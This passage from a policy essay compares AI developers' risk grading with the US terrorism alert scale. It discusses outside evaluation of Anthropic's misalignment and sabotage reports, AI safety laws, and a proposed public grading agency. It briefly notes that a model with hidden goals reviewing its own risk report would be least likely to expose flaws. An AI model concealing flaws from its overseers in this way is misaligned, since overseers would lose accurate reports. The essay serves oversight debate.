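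Developers can also reply that early disclosure hurts them more than silence would. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Critics can quote each disclosure of that kind, and it can worry customers. A rival that published a vague page and no private version would have given METR nothing to compare. The complaint is fair, and it is mostly an argument for requiring every developer to disclose the same things.

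### The US terrorism scale of 2002 to 2011

Having a government assign the grade would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but governments have interests too. The United States once ran a five-grade public scale for terrorism, a threat from people who can follow the news. President George W. Bush set up this scale, the Homeland Security Advisory System, in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its grades were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

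Bush's directive defined the risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, which is close to expected harm. Officials had to consider whether their information was credible and corroborated, and whether the threat was specific and imminent, but the directive attached no figures to any grade. Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each colour, while states, cities and companies could choose their own.

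The scale started at yellow, and officials raised it eight times:

| Dates | Grade | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country |
| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange | Whole country |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange | Whole country |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange | Financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington |
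| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange | Public transport |
| From 10 August 2006 | Red for three days, then orange | Flights from Britain (other flights went straight to orange) |

The national grade was orange for 93 days in nine years and yellow the rest of the time. It never fell to blue or green, so in practice the country used only two of the five grades. Orange, which meant "high", became the normal grade for aviation and stayed in place from August 2006 until the system ended in 2011.

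Most of the warnings didn't say where or when an attack might come, and few people knew what to do differently when the level was orange. When officials gave specific advice in February 2003, it included storing plastic sheeting and duct tape, and people soon mocked it. Cities paid for the extra policing, and the US Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that the alert and the war in Iraq were together costing them about $70 million a week. Nobody could say whether the money had achieved anything, since any plotters could have waited until the level dropped to yellow.

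Suspicions of political motives did further damage. The alert of August 2004 came three days after the Democratic Party's convention, and reporters soon learned that much of the intelligence behind it was three or four years old. The information was real, and old surveillance can still be used in a new attack, but officials had not made its age clear at first. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote in a memoir that two senior colleagues had urged him to raise the grade just before that year's presidential election. He refused, and wondered whether the request was political. Others involved rejected the suggestion. The sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that President Bush's approval rating tended to rise by nearly three points in the week after a government terror warning. That is only a correlation, but it shows why people might distrust an elected government to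 issue warnings.

The homeland security department also had an incentive to keep the grade high, because it paid little of the cost of an orange alert but would have taken much of the blame for an attack on a day graded yellow. Lowering the grade was risky for the official who signed the order, which helps explain why aviation stayed at orange for years. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because raising the grade costs it money.

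A task force reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the scale, and in April 2011 the department replaced it with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The new system dropped the colours and used two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a credible, specific and impending one. An alert names the places or people at risk where possible, recommends actions, and expires on a stated date unless the department extends it. The expiry date was probably the best change, because officials no longer had to take responsibility for declaring that a danger had passed.

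The new thresholds were too high. The department issued no alerts in the first four and a half years, so in December 2015 it added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends. Google DeepMind's "tracked" levels are a similar fix.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would leave each company free to be stricter. Some companies currently have no threshold to compare. Of the twelve published policies in a METR survey they cite, nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

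The case for a common minimum is most persuasive on competition. If one company adopts a weak or uncheckable trigger, others face pressure to match it, and because the triggers differ, each can claim to have kept a similar promise. A common minimum would make the weak trigger visible. It would also leave less room for clauses like OpenAI's, because a company could not use a rival's lower standard to justify going below the minimum.

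But a company could still test badly, or describe a borderline result as a clear pass. In August Anthropic had a good numerical threshold, a factor of two, and the dispute was over what the company told the public about a figure of 1.97. Anterola and colleagues accept that no one could enforce their minimum until a body had the power to audit companies and punish breaches.

### Evaluators with internal access

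METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest trial so far of outside evaluation. The terms have varied from one engagement to the next:

| Work, all in 2026 | What METR had | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access | Review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Review of the August report on misalignment, October | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
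| Assessment of acceleration, November | About eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact, and that they, as reviewers, changed none of their conclusions. They expected future work to have different terms. The right to disclose redactions improves on a silent veto because readers at least learn that something is missing. METR has also reviewed redactions that Anthropic made to its own report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave it the full text of the February report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

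METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it depends on them to invite it to evaluate their models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It does accept access and free use of models from the companies, and it lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. Reassuringly, METR published its criticism of the August report two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

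The weaker point is that the company chooses what to share and whether to take part, whereas NOAA needs no one's permission to observe the Sun. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British institute, presumably AISI. In December, a Foreign Office minister nevertheless told an MP that AISI continues to test the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both reports can be true if AISI tests most such models.

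Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, listed in the table of contents as "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Asking a model to look for flaws in an argument about misaligned models takes little effort and may find some. It can't count as independent review, because a model with hidden goals would be the least likely to point out an important flaw.

### What the law requires

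Three sets of rules now refer to developers' frameworks:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Thresholds | Large developers publish a framework describing the thresholds they use | Broadly follows California | Signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that no model of theirs has reached |
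| Reports | Results of risk assessments at release; summaries on internal use to the state | Broadly follows California | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

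Both American laws target catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither sets the capability at which a developer must act. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and the state can fine it for breaking that framework, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Wording such as "may consider" could keep it unclear for a long time.

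SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An accurate sentence that omits its uncertainty, like the one about a factor of two, would be hard to judge under that rule. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the full text for five years, which is useful because someone can check it later.

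The EU code goes furthest towards a checkable scale. It is voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier their models have reached so far, and may give a range of dates or probabilities. If the AI Office kept those estimates and compared them with what happened, it would have the start of a forecast archive. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but allows exceptions, such as for models similar to one already shown to be safe.

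The developer still assigns the grade under all three rules. Regulators can demand documents and punish some failures, but none of the rules has a public official announce that a model is "High" or "Critical".

### Amodei's proposal, and a public issuer

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes stricter legislation that would require the most advanced developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. White's letter to the Commons committee describes a further element as "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

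The law would fix the weakest part of METR's arrangement, since a company could no longer turn the evaluators away. It would also apply to every leading developer, so the honest ones would lose less by disclosing. Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover and has an interest in rules his company already finds manageable. That is a reason to check the details, especially who appoints the evaluators and whether they can publish without the company's consent.

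A power to block training would also require someone in government to decide when a risk is too great, which is itself a form of grading. It would be better for one agency to assign the grade and another to decide whether to stop the training, because the first would then have less reason to distort the grade. Williams and Freund worried about this kind of distortion when a grade automatically triggers an expensive response.

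Such an agency would need technical staff, the right to test unreleased models, and some protection from ministers who want their country to win the AI race or want to keep a large employer happy. It would also have to keep the evidence secret, or developers would have the same reason to withhold it that Anthropic gave the Commons committee. But it could publish the grade, a probability and an expiry date, since competitors couldn't use these to build anything. After several years, outsiders could check the probabilities against later test results to see whether they had been consistently too high or too low.
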